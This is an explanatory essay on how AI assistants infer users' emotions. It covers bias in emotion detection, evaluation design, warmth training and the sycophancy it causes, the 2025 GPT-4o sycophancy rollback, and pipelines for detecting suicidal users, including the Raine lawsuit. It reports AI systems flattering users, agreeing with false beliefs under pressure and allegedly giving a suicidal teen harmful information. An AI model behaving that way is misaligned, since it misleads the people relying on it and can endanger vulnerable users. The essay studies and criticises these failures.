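Okawa and colleagues tested for demographic bias by having Llama 405B answer the same 2,700 scenarios as in their accuracy test, but "as a woman", "as a Black person" and so on. Accuracy was lower for female, Black, low-income and less educated personas than for male, White, high-income and highly educated ones, and lowest for a low-income Black woman. As an Asian person, the model often labelled anger, fear and sadness as "shame". As a physically disabled person, it answered "frustration" for 26.5% of all scenarios. Switching from an able-bodied to a disabled persona changed 744 answers, or 28%, although some answers might change with any rewording.

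These results do not directly measure how well the model reads users from those groups, because the persona was the *reader* of the scenario, whereas a disabled user of an assistant is the *writer* of the message. The stereotypes the experiment revealed could still affect readings of users, for instance if a stored profile says that someone is disabled. But when Li and colleagues gave models the author's age, gender and race, agreement with the author improved very slightly, so such information doesn't always make readings worse.

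Okawa and colleagues also gave 60 people one scenario for each of the 135 emotion words and asked them to choose among six broad emotions. Like the model's Black personas, Black participants were more likely to read fear as anger, and women, like the female personas, were more likely to read anger as fear. But women were more accurate than men overall, the opposite of the model's pattern. Only 16 participants were Black and two were Asian. "Shame" and "frustration" were not among the six options, so the comparison can't show whether real people share those two biases.

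*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance et al., 2025) tested how models detect emotion in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The study used 875 tweets from Los Angeles, half of them with many features of AAVE. Black annotators who speak the dialect labelled that half. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60% of the non-angry AAVE tweets, compared with 25% of those in General American English. Models based on GPT and BERT also had error rates more than twice as high for AAVE.

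Profanity, which need not signal anger, influenced both the models and outside annotators more than it influenced the Black annotators. Similarly, "You're a fool" can be an insult in one community and friendly banter in another. If a company trained and tested a classifier on outsiders' labels, the classifier would learn their misreadings and the company would count them as correct. The 35-point gap is hard to dismiss, even though only three annotators spoke the dialect, the tweets date from 2010 to 2014, and the people who wrote them never said what they felt.

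In the real conversations that Lubrano and colleagues collected, the partial-credit score was 0.310 for participants without a mental-health diagnosis and 0.202 for those with one. All eleven models showed this difference. But there were only eleven participants, five with a diagnosis, so a few people with unusual writing habits could have caused the gap. Human observers also read some groups less accurately. *Do you feel me?* found that people watching video clips read sadness and happiness less accurately in autistic narrators than in non-autistic ones, but it found no such difference for anger or fear.

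### Messages that need their own tests

Average scores can hide failures on particular kinds of message, such as sarcasm. "I love morning classes", an example from Li and colleagues, could express joy or annoyance. A team can test for such failures by keeping the sentence and changing the message before it. In one version, the user has just got the timetable they wanted; in the other, they have been up since five.

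People writing in a second language may sound angrier than they are because they don't know a softer phrasing. "I want refund now" could be a calm request. The studies above offer little help because Lubrano and colleagues recruited only native English speakers, and Li and colleagues analysed age, gender and race but not first language. A team with many second-language users has to collect its own examples, preferably letting people report their feelings in their first language.

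In role-play, the emotion in the text may belong to a character. A user writing a scene about an eviction could be enjoying themselves or writing about their own life. The test set should include fiction, with separate labels for the character's emotions and the user's.

Users also mask their feelings, as when someone writes "I'm fine, I just need the CV done". ACL's *PsyDefDetect shared task*, a 2026 competition on detecting psychological defences in emotional-support dialogues, is based on the idea that such defences shape what people disclose. But a system that infers hidden misery from every "I'm fine" would often be wrong, and would irritate users. Taking users at their word is a sensible default, since in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, observers who relied on what people said were better at working out what they were thinking.

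### A test for the example assistant

The team could recruit 400 consenting users, choose one ordinary message from each at random, and ask about it straight after they send it. Taking one message per person stops a few talkative users from dominating the result. The questions should cover what the user felt, what they meant to express and what they wanted from the reply, with "nothing in particular" as an option. *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (2026) describes a system that also asks people how confident they are in their answers. Doing the same would let the team analyse doubtful answers separately. Sun and colleagues paid £4.20 for each first-person account, including fees, so 400 reports would cost £1,680 at the same rate. The sample will still miss people who were too upset to take part.

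With 400 messages, the margin of error for overall accuracy is about 5 percentage points either way. For a group of 50 users it is about 14 points. A sample that small can reveal a gap like SpanEmo's but not a moderate one, so the team needs extra volunteers from groups it has reason to worry about. It should report false alarms and missed cases separately for each group, because two groups can have similar overall accuracy even when one gets far more false readings of anger. It can also run the same messages with different stated identities and count how many labels change.

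Next, the team should check calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match actual accuracy. The usual method sorts labels into bins by probability and averages the gaps:

average gap = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |*a*ᵦ − *p*ᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of labels in a bin, *N* the total, *a*ᵦ the share that are right and *p*ᵦ the average stated probability. Suppose 300 labels have a probability of about 0.6 and 180 of them are right, while 100 have a probability of about 0.9 and only 70 are right. The average gap is (300 × 0 + 100 × 0.2) / 400 = 0.05, or 5 points. The average is small even though the system is overconfident by 20 points about the labels it is most likely to act on, so the team should look at each bin as well as the average.

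Asking a chatbot how sure it is may not show whether its reading is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports miscalibrated confidence in six leading models that judged authors' ages, and emotion is no easier to verify. Hryhoryeva and colleagues noticed that their models tended to choose overly strong ratings, so they told the models to pick the weakest rating that the text supported. A team could test whether the same instruction improves agreement with users.

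The system also needs a "cannot tell" option. Li and colleagues gave both people and models an "unrecognizable" option for posts they couldn't label with confidence. To test this, the team should report how often the system gives a label and how often those labels are right. A system that labels 60% of messages and gets 80% of those right may be more useful than one that labels everything and gets 65% right. But a system could score well by refusing to label most messages in one dialect, so the team should also report refusals by group.

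Finally, the team should compare inference with asking the user. Hryhoryeva and colleagues also predicted how people's feelings would change by their next entry. A simple formula using only the person's last self-rating achieved a correlation of 0.62 for valence, compared with 0.43 for a baseline that also used the text. Their winning system did not use the text. Part of this result is arithmetic, since someone at the top of a scale can only go down, but it suggests that one recent answer from a user can be more useful than a detailed analysis of what they write.

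The team could randomly assign consenting users to two versions of the assistant. One version acts on the inferred label. When the other detects a possible difficulty, it asks a short question, such as whether the user wants help with the eviction notice or would rather talk about it first. Users in both groups then say whether the reply suited them, and the team counts ignored questions and abandoned conversations as drawbacks of asking. If the inferred label does no better than the question, the team can drop the label and won't have to repeat these tests whenever the model changes.

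## Deciding how the assistant should respond

Once an assistant suspects a feeling, it has six basic options, which it can combine.

| Response | Reason for | Reason against |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing about it | The user came for help with a task, and the reading may be wrong | Silence seems callous if the user has just mentioned something terrible |
| Change the tone | A gentler reply does little harm if the reading is wrong | A model that softens its tone may soften the facts too |
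| Ask | The user knows the answer, and one question may settle what help they want | An exhausted user may not want to answer questions |
| Name the feeling | The user can correct a wrong reading | A wrong guess is irritating, and a right one can feel intrusive |
| Change the content | The date of a court hearing is useful whether the user is frightened or furious | The assistant may answer a question that nobody asked |
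| Offer outside help | A lawyer, doctor or friend can do things that a chatbot can't | The user may take a phone number as a way of ending the conversation |

Naming the user's feeling requires the most accurate reading. If the system in the earlier example of 1,000 ordinary messages told each user it flagged "You sound sad", it would be wrong 14 times out of 15.

For the eviction message, a reply that names the feeling might begin, "You sound desperate, and I'm so sorry." This is probably accurate, but the user already knows it. A reply that asks what the user wants might offer to go through the notice or just talk. A reply that adapts its content to the feeling could say, "The notice should give a date, and you may have more options before that date than after it. What does it say, and where do you live? I can help you find free legal advice."

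The third reply is the most useful of these, and its usefulness doesn't depend on whether the user feels despair, shame or anger. It would be better if it opened with a short acknowledgement, such as "That's a lot to deal with at once." Because of the last sentence of the user's message, the assistant should also check separately for suicidal thoughts.

### Recognising a feeling without mirroring it

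Recognising a user's feeling means taking it into account, while mirroring it means adopting it, often along with the user's opinion. Suppose an evicted tenant writes that their landlord is a crook who has ruined their life. An assistant that mirrors the tenant's anger might agree that the landlord is disgusting and deserves to be punished. One that only recognises the anger might acknowledge how infuriating it is to lose a home, then ask whether the landlord gave the required notice. The question matters because the assistant has only the tenant's account, and the tenant may have a strong case or none.

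People often express a feeling and make a claim in the same sentence, which makes it easy to mistake agreement for care. "Nobody will ever rent to me again" expresses despair and makes a prediction that is probably false. An assistant can accept the despair while disputing the prediction. Friends often let such claims pass out of kindness, and language models may learn to do the same from what people write.

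Agreement can also affect what users do next. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 participants, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science*. Validating replies made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet people preferred those replies. A friendly style also makes mistakes harder to notice. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong.

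### Do empathetic replies help?

The evidence that people like empathetic replies is stronger than the evidence that the empathy does them good. In a direct test in 2002, Jonathan Klein, Youngme Moon and Rosalind Picard frustrated people with a computer game that had deliberate delays, then gave them one of three text programs. One ignored their feelings, one let them report problems and vent, and one responded with active listening and sympathy. People who got the sympathetic program chose to keep playing significantly longer. A few sentences can therefore probably undo some frustration, although people may play longer without feeling better.

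The randomised trial of Therabot, the expert-tuned therapy chatbot, measured symptoms instead. It assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to four weeks with the chatbot or to a waiting list. Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list, a large standardised effect of about 0.85. But Therabot also taught therapeutic techniques, and people on the waiting list had no chatbot, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from empathy.

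The example assistant's team could isolate that effect by randomly choosing whether each user gets the same advice with or without an empathetic opening. A day later, the team should ask users whether they liked the reply and whether they did anything about the problem.

### Training models to be warm

Developers often want an assistant to be warm in general, not just to add a few kind sentences. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested how training a model to be warm affects its accuracy. They expected accuracy to fall because people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others, and a model trained on warm language might learn both habits.

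Researchers took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 responses in a warmer style, telling it to preserve the meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They compared each warm model with the original version on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

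The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Training them to be warm raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, but the average is safer to quote. The size of the increase depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
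| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of any of three emotions | 8.9 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the belief, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap, so sadness accounts for most of the extra effect of emotion. This matters for the eviction message because a wrong answer about the law would be especially harmful to its author.

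Ibrahim and colleagues also tried to rule out other causes. Warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in error rates from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The researchers then trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The effect on error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also tended to raise errors, but less consistently than training did.

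### A challenge to the warmth result

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that separating the effect of warmth from the effect of the training data requires a control trained on the same conversations with the tone unchanged. They rebuilt the experiment with such a control, using 15,870 conversations and three small models. The control often did as badly as the warm version or worse. For example, Llama 3.1 8B lost 9 points on common misconceptions either way, and a DeepSeek model lost 14 points on trivia with neutral training but only 5 with warm training. They attribute the declines to training on long chats, which they say makes a model worse at short factual questions, whatever the tone.

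This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't overturn the first study. Shi and colleagues used ten times as much training data and only models of about 8 billion parameters, which may lose more of their abilities in any fine-tuning. In Ibrahim and colleagues' cold control, the models had at least 32 billion parameters and stayed accurate. The rewriting may also have improved some of the original ChatGPT responses, which would make warm training look better than neutral training.

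A second experiment by Shi and colleagues supports the concern about warmth more than their title suggests. They collected 4,803 training examples similar to the test tasks. In one version of the data, GPT-4o answered everything warmly. In the other, it matched its tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The table gives scores on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, with higher scores indicating more honesty.

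| Model | Before training | Warm everywhere | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models, and each did better when its tone was matched to the task. The test has only 125 questions, so the smallest drop could be due to chance. On trivia and common misconceptions, however, uniform warmth lowered scores by at most 3 points. Together, the two studies suggest that poorly matched training data causes some of the damage, and that indiscriminate warmth makes models less likely to tell users things they don't want to hear.

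Tone also matters for teams that only write prompts. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to always be warm, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about emotional content and direct about facts gave the best trivia score of the eight prompts tested. But on a test of agreement with users' opinions, even the best prompt left 89% of the model's answers sycophantic, so instructions alone are a weak remedy.

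Emotional messages can cause errors even in models that haven't been trained to be warm. The same researchers added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 test questions. The original Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes offered crisis resources instead of answering. Emotion doesn't always make answers worse, since honesty rose in all six models they tested this way. But when a frightened user asks about a drug dose, the assistant should still tell them the dose.

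### Steering between flattery and harshness

Sofroniew and colleagues changed the warmth of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without further training by adding emotion vectors to its activations. In conversations where a user pushes back against the model's earlier answer, they scored how far the model gave in (sycophancy) and how needlessly critical it was (harshness). Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector increased sycophancy, while subtracting it made the model less sycophantic but harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made the model harsher, but had mixed effects on sycophancy.

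In one example, a user believes their paintings predict disasters and is now scared to paint. Without steering, the model points out that people remember coincidences and forget misses, suggests a dated and sealed test, and says the fear itself is worth addressing. With the "loving" vector added at a tenth of the activations' typical size, it calls the paintings a gift and asks what the user would love to paint next. With that vector subtracted, it gives much the same arguments as the unsteered model but leaves out the concern for the user. Subtracting "calm" is worse, because the model swears at the user and declares they are having a breakdown.

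Training can teach a model to be gentle about the fear and firm about the prediction, whereas steering pushes it in one fixed direction, so developers don't have to choose a point between flattery and cruelty. The unsteered reply was already both gentle and firm. The researchers also looked at a user who had dropped most of their friends in favour of the chatbot. The "loving" reading was high both before and after post-training, but the post-trained model expressed its concern more directly, so a strong "loving" reading evidently doesn't stop a model from saying something unwelcome.

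The experiment shows that the same internal direction can affect both kindness and agreement, so training that strengthens one without checking the other is risky. It is unclear how large the risk is in ordinary training, because the researchers manipulated the vectors far more crudely than training would. In a summary of the work, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest including examples of "composed empathy" in pretraining data, but leave the idea for future research.

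### How user approval misled the training of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Four days later it started to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which uses several reward signals to score each response and makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

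Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest reply has the higher combined score, 0.77 to 0.63. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Training then favours flattery, even though the individual scores haven't changed.

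OpenAI's checks before the release did not prevent this. The new model did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' response, which it now calls the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Both accounts are the company's own, and neither includes an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes. But OpenAI had little reason to claim falsely that it overruled its testers.

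For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040 (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free accounts and 75% for paid ones. However, a model trained against a sycophancy score may still learn forms of flattery that the score misses. Users then complained that GPT-5 was too formal. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's announcement that it had made the model warmer and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

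Later evaluations examine whole conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update, reports tests in which simulated users repeatedly pressure the model and a grader checks every reply. On emotional reliance, 96.1% of the new Sol model's replies complied with policy, compared with 98.9% for the previous default model. OpenAI treats these results as comparable. The card has no separate section on sycophancy, so outsiders can't use it to see how the GPT-5 sycophancy figures have changed.

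The problem goes beyond one company. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports a UNESCO-backed study in which every model tested eventually abandoned accurate answers when users pushed back.

### Rules for confidence and stakes

A team can decide how sure the assistant must be by comparing the benefit of a response when the reading is right, *b*, with its cost when the reading is wrong, *c*. If *p* is the probability that the reading is right, the response is worthwhile when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means

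*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

Different responses need different confidence thresholds, because they differ in how much good they do when right and how much harm they do when wrong. Suppose that naming a user's sadness does 1 unit of good if the user is sad and 3 units of harm if not. The assistant should then name it only when more than 75% sure. If a link to free legal advice does 20 units of good for someone facing eviction and 1 unit of harm to anyone else by wasting their time, a 5% chance that the user faces eviction is enough to offer it. The team has to choose these values itself, and the probabilities must be well calibrated.

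| | Little at stake | A lot at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of the feeling | Do the task and leave the feeling unmentioned | Give information that helps whatever the user feels, and ask one short question |
| Fairly sure of the feeling | Adjust the tone, and mention the feeling only if the user has | Acknowledge the difficulty briefly, deal with the most urgent problem and offer outside help |

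In every case, the inferred feeling may change the wording, order and length of an answer but not its facts. The team can test this by asking the assistant a few hundred factual questions twice, once as written and once with a sad sentence added, and counting how many answers become wrong or disappear. It should repeat the test with a mistaken belief added to each question, because the warm models made the most errors in that condition. Raters judging tone should compare pairs of replies, because Shi and colleagues found that people use rating scales differently but tend to agree on which of two replies is more empathetic.

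The assistant should usually not mention feelings when its only evidence is style, such as short sentences or missing punctuation. The same applies when the feeling belongs to a character in a story, or when the inference comes from a stored profile instead of the current conversation. If a user has already declined to talk about their feelings, the assistant should not ask again. Someone who wants a resignation letter checked in the next five minutes probably needs the corrections first, even if the letter is obviously angry. The assistant could still point out that one sentence might lose them a reference, without commenting on their mood.

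These defaults don't apply to signs of immediate danger. Someone could die if the assistant says nothing, so it may need to ask a direct question even when it is far from sure.

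## Detecting users in acute distress

Detecting a user who may be about to attempt suicide differs from recognising sadness. Very few users are at such risk in any given week, so even a good detector will flag many people who are safe. Missing a user who is in danger can contribute to a death, whereas misreading a mood usually leads only to a clumsy sentence. Developers also rarely learn whether a flag was right, because a user who stops writing may have felt better, lost interest or come to harm.

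Strong emotion is weak evidence of danger, since someone who has decided to die may calmly ask for help with a will. Signs of danger can also be spread over weeks of conversation, with no single message that would worry anyone.

### How rare these conversations are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) is the source of the earlier estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also includes estimates for two other groups and test results for an updated version of GPT-5.

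| | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Replies that met OpenAI's policy, before and after the update | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

Some users belong to more than one group. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025, so 0.15% of them is more than a million people.

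These shares are uncertain because OpenAI estimated them with a detector. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of users would produce an estimate of 0.1% even if nobody were in danger. A detector would also miss people who hide their intentions. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly, and that its estimates may change materially.

The last two columns describe how well the model replied, not how well the system detected users in distress. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so the error rates are higher than in ordinary use. An automated grader produced the policy scores, and the clinicians who compared replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 91% therefore partly measures how closely the model follows OpenAI's idea of a good reply. OpenAI's August 2026 figure for emotional reliance, 96.1%, comes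 from a different test with simulated users, so it isn't evidence of a decline from 97%.

OpenAI did not publish its detector's precision or recall with these results. In a footnote, it compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### The arithmetic for one million users

Suppose 0.15% of the example assistant's million weekly users, or 1,500 people, are in danger. A detector with 90% recall finds 1,350 of them and misses 150. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, it produces 9,985 false alarms, and its precision is

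1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) = 12%

Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises precision to about 57%. A second check on the flagged conversations can raise it too. The last row of the table shows the result if this check keeps 95% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms.

| Detector | In danger and flagged | In danger and missed | Safe but flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
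| 0.1% false alarms | 1,350 | 150 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 1% false alarms, then a second check | 1,283 | 217 | 499 | 72% |

The second row is optimistic because raising a detector's threshold to reduce false alarms normally lowers recall too. Keeping recall at 90% would take a better detector. The second check also misses another 67 people who are in danger. Rarer conditions are even harder to detect accurately. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07% for psychosis or mania, a detector with 90% recall and 1% false alarms would have a precision of only 6%.

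A supplier who advertises a false-alarm rate of 0.1% may mean 0.1% of safe users or 0.1% of their messages. If each safe user sends 20 messages a week and the classifier wrongly flags each message with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others, it will flag about 2% of safe users at least once that week, or nearly 20,000 in every million.

### From a flagged message to a phone call

Because no single detector is good enough, companies screen for acute distress in several stages. The early stages use few resources and cover every conversation. The later ones use many resources or are intrusive, so they should cover very few conversations.

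Detection usually starts with a classifier that scans messages. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025) describes a small AI model that checks active conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal thoughts. The model also flags fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, so a novelist may trigger it even when it is working as intended. Classifiers can also underestimate the severity of content. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that it had failed to block some content for this reason.

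The next stage uses the whole conversation. "I don't know what to do anymore" is ambiguous after an eviction notice, but much more worrying if the user wrote an hour earlier that their family would be better off without them. OpenAI was also working on cases where someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then starts another. Simply counting flags would be a poor way to combine evidence, because heavy users collect more false ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per message, someone who sends 4,000 messages a week would get about four false flags a week.

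A flag can then change which model replies. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking, which the company believes apply safety guidelines more consistently. The user may not notice the change, so a false alarm does little harm beyond a slower answer.

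Replying well to a user in acute distress is harder in a long conversation than after a single message. Anthropic tested its models in three ways, without the Claude.ai system prompt.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message that clearly indicates risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| A conversation over several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation from an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

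The percentages are the share of appropriate replies. In the last test, Anthropic took conversations that users had shared as feedback, some of which an older Claude model had handled badly, and had the newer model continue from the middle. This test therefore measures whether a model can recover from a bad start rather than how often it would make one. Opus 4.1 scored almost as well as its successors on single messages but far worse on the other two tests, so a team that tests only single messages could easily release a model that fails in long conversations. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations, but it used a different test, so the two companies' scores are not comparable.

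Crisis resources usually appear alongside the reply. When a conversation is flagged, Claude.ai shows a banner that directs the user to a helpline or a trained professional. ThroughLine, a company that maintains a directory of crisis services in more than 170 countries, supplies the details. Coverage by country matters because an American helpline number is of little use to someone in Japan. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* also describes a free safety plan, which in clinical practice is a short written list of a person's warning signs, ways of coping and people to call.

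Human review is slower and requires someone to read a private conversation. If each review took ten minutes, the example assistant would need 47 full-time reviewers to check all 11,335 people flagged by the detector with a 1% false alarm rate. After the second check, it would need seven or eight, plus cover for nights and weekends. Anthropic also has internal procedures for concerns that reach it in other ways, such as a report from a user or a third party. Its staff then assess how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is.

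The last stage is contact with someone outside the conversation. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional version of this for adults, which launched in May 2026. A user nominates another adult, who must accept within a week. If the automated system detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in, without any of the chat. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts.

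Telling the user first gives them a chance to make contact themselves. It may also frighten some people into closing the app. OpenAI has not published how many people have signed up, how many alerts it sends or how often they help, so there is no way yet to tell whether the feature prevents harm.

### What each error costs

When the classifier misses a case, the model that writes the reply can still detect the danger and include a question about it. But without a flag there will be no banner, review or alert, so any help depends on that model, which may also have misread the conversation.

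The 9,985 false alarms might come from nurses, crime writers, students researching suicide prevention and users who say they want to die as a figure of speech. Others would come from users who are miserable but not suicidal, some of whom might welcome a helpline number. For most people wrongly flagged, an unnecessary banner is a small annoyance. At 12% precision, the banner appears to about seven safe users for every one in danger, which seems well worth it.

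The same precision would be unacceptable for alerts to relatives, since seven families would get a frightening false alarm for every warranted alert. Some users would then have to explain a private conversation to a parent or partner. The rule from the last section, *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*), therefore gives a different threshold at each stage of the pipeline, and a team that uses one threshold throughout will either show too few banners or send too many alerts.

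Showing helpline banners too often can still do harm. Users may learn to ignore them, and someone who gets one every time they mention feeling low may stop mentioning it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The case has become the main test of what a provider owes a user after its system has flagged them.

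The family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image for signs of self-harm. It allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, and the weekly number rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April. The lawyers also allege that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that Adam was 16, and that OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although it routinely blocked requests for copyrighted text.

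On his last night, Adam sent a photograph that showed preparations for suicide, and the lawyers allege that OpenAI's moderation tool gave it a self-harm score of 0%. If so, a classifier that judged each image on its own missed a meaning that the earlier conversations would have made obvious. The lawyers also cite OpenAI documentation that lists the tool's accuracy as up to 99.8%. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events, because a detector that never flagged anyone in the example above would be 99.85% accurate.

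The lawyers also criticise how OpenAI tested and instructed GPT-4o, the model Adam used. They cite results OpenAI published later, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on one self-harm test with single prompts and 73.5% with conversations of several turns. They allege that in May 2024 the company replaced a flat refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to let users feel heard and never leave the conversation. That change is easier to defend than the rest of the alleged conduct, because a chatbot that ends the conversation may leave a suicidal person alone. The more serious allegation is that ChatGPT gave Adam harmful information and discouraged him from letting his family see how bad things were.

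OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Insurance Journal (2025), it told the court in November 2025 that the full chat history showed Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also argued that Adam broke the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context.

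Both accounts could be partly true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still do harm in its other messages. If the flag counts are right, they weaken the argument about disguise, since the system detected signs of danger anyway. But a logged score doesn't mean that anyone at OpenAI knew about it, and the parents still have to show that a different response would probably have changed the outcome. The case may depend on whether an automated flag counts as knowledge, and on how a reasonable company would have responded to 377 of them.

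No court has answered those questions. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined *Raine* with eleven similar cases in February 2026, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused them all until a trial judge took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the group of lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs. These decisions are procedural and make no finding about what ChatGPT did.

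State governments have since brought their own cases. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe suits announced on 14 October 2026 by the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. In the October suits, the states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, for example by encouraging suicide or failing to discourage it. They also allege that the company used flattery and imitation of human emotion to keep people using ChatGPT. The suits are largely about what OpenAI told the public, so a state could win without a court deciding what the company owed any particular user it had flagged.

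### Should the company step in?

Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that develops guidance for the industry, asks how developers can tell which users need help and what responsibility developers have to help them. It notes that many people who rely on chatbots as their main or only mental-health support have never been diagnosed or treated. For these users, the developer may be the only one who knows something is wrong.

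The argument from a duty to rescue rests on the common view that someone who can save a life with little burden to themselves ought to do it. A chatbot company also has a closer connection to the user than a passer-by has, because it built the system the user is confiding in and profits from it. The argument is strong for asking a direct question and offering a helpline, which impose almost no burden, but weaker for contacting other people, because the user bears most of the harm if the company is wrong.

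Detecting distress also reduces users' privacy. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and with human review, a stranger may read them. The flag itself is sensitive information, which the company then has to protect or delete.

Intervention can also discourage people from speaking openly. An assistant that might message relatives could drive away people who turned to AI to avoid burdening others, which was the most common reason for turning to AI in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues. Those who stay could learn to avoid the words that trigger a flag. The assistant would then detect fewer people in danger, and its statistics might look better as a result. The size of this effect is unclear, but a team could get some evidence by telling a random half of consenting users about the alerts and comparing what the two groups are willing to discuss.

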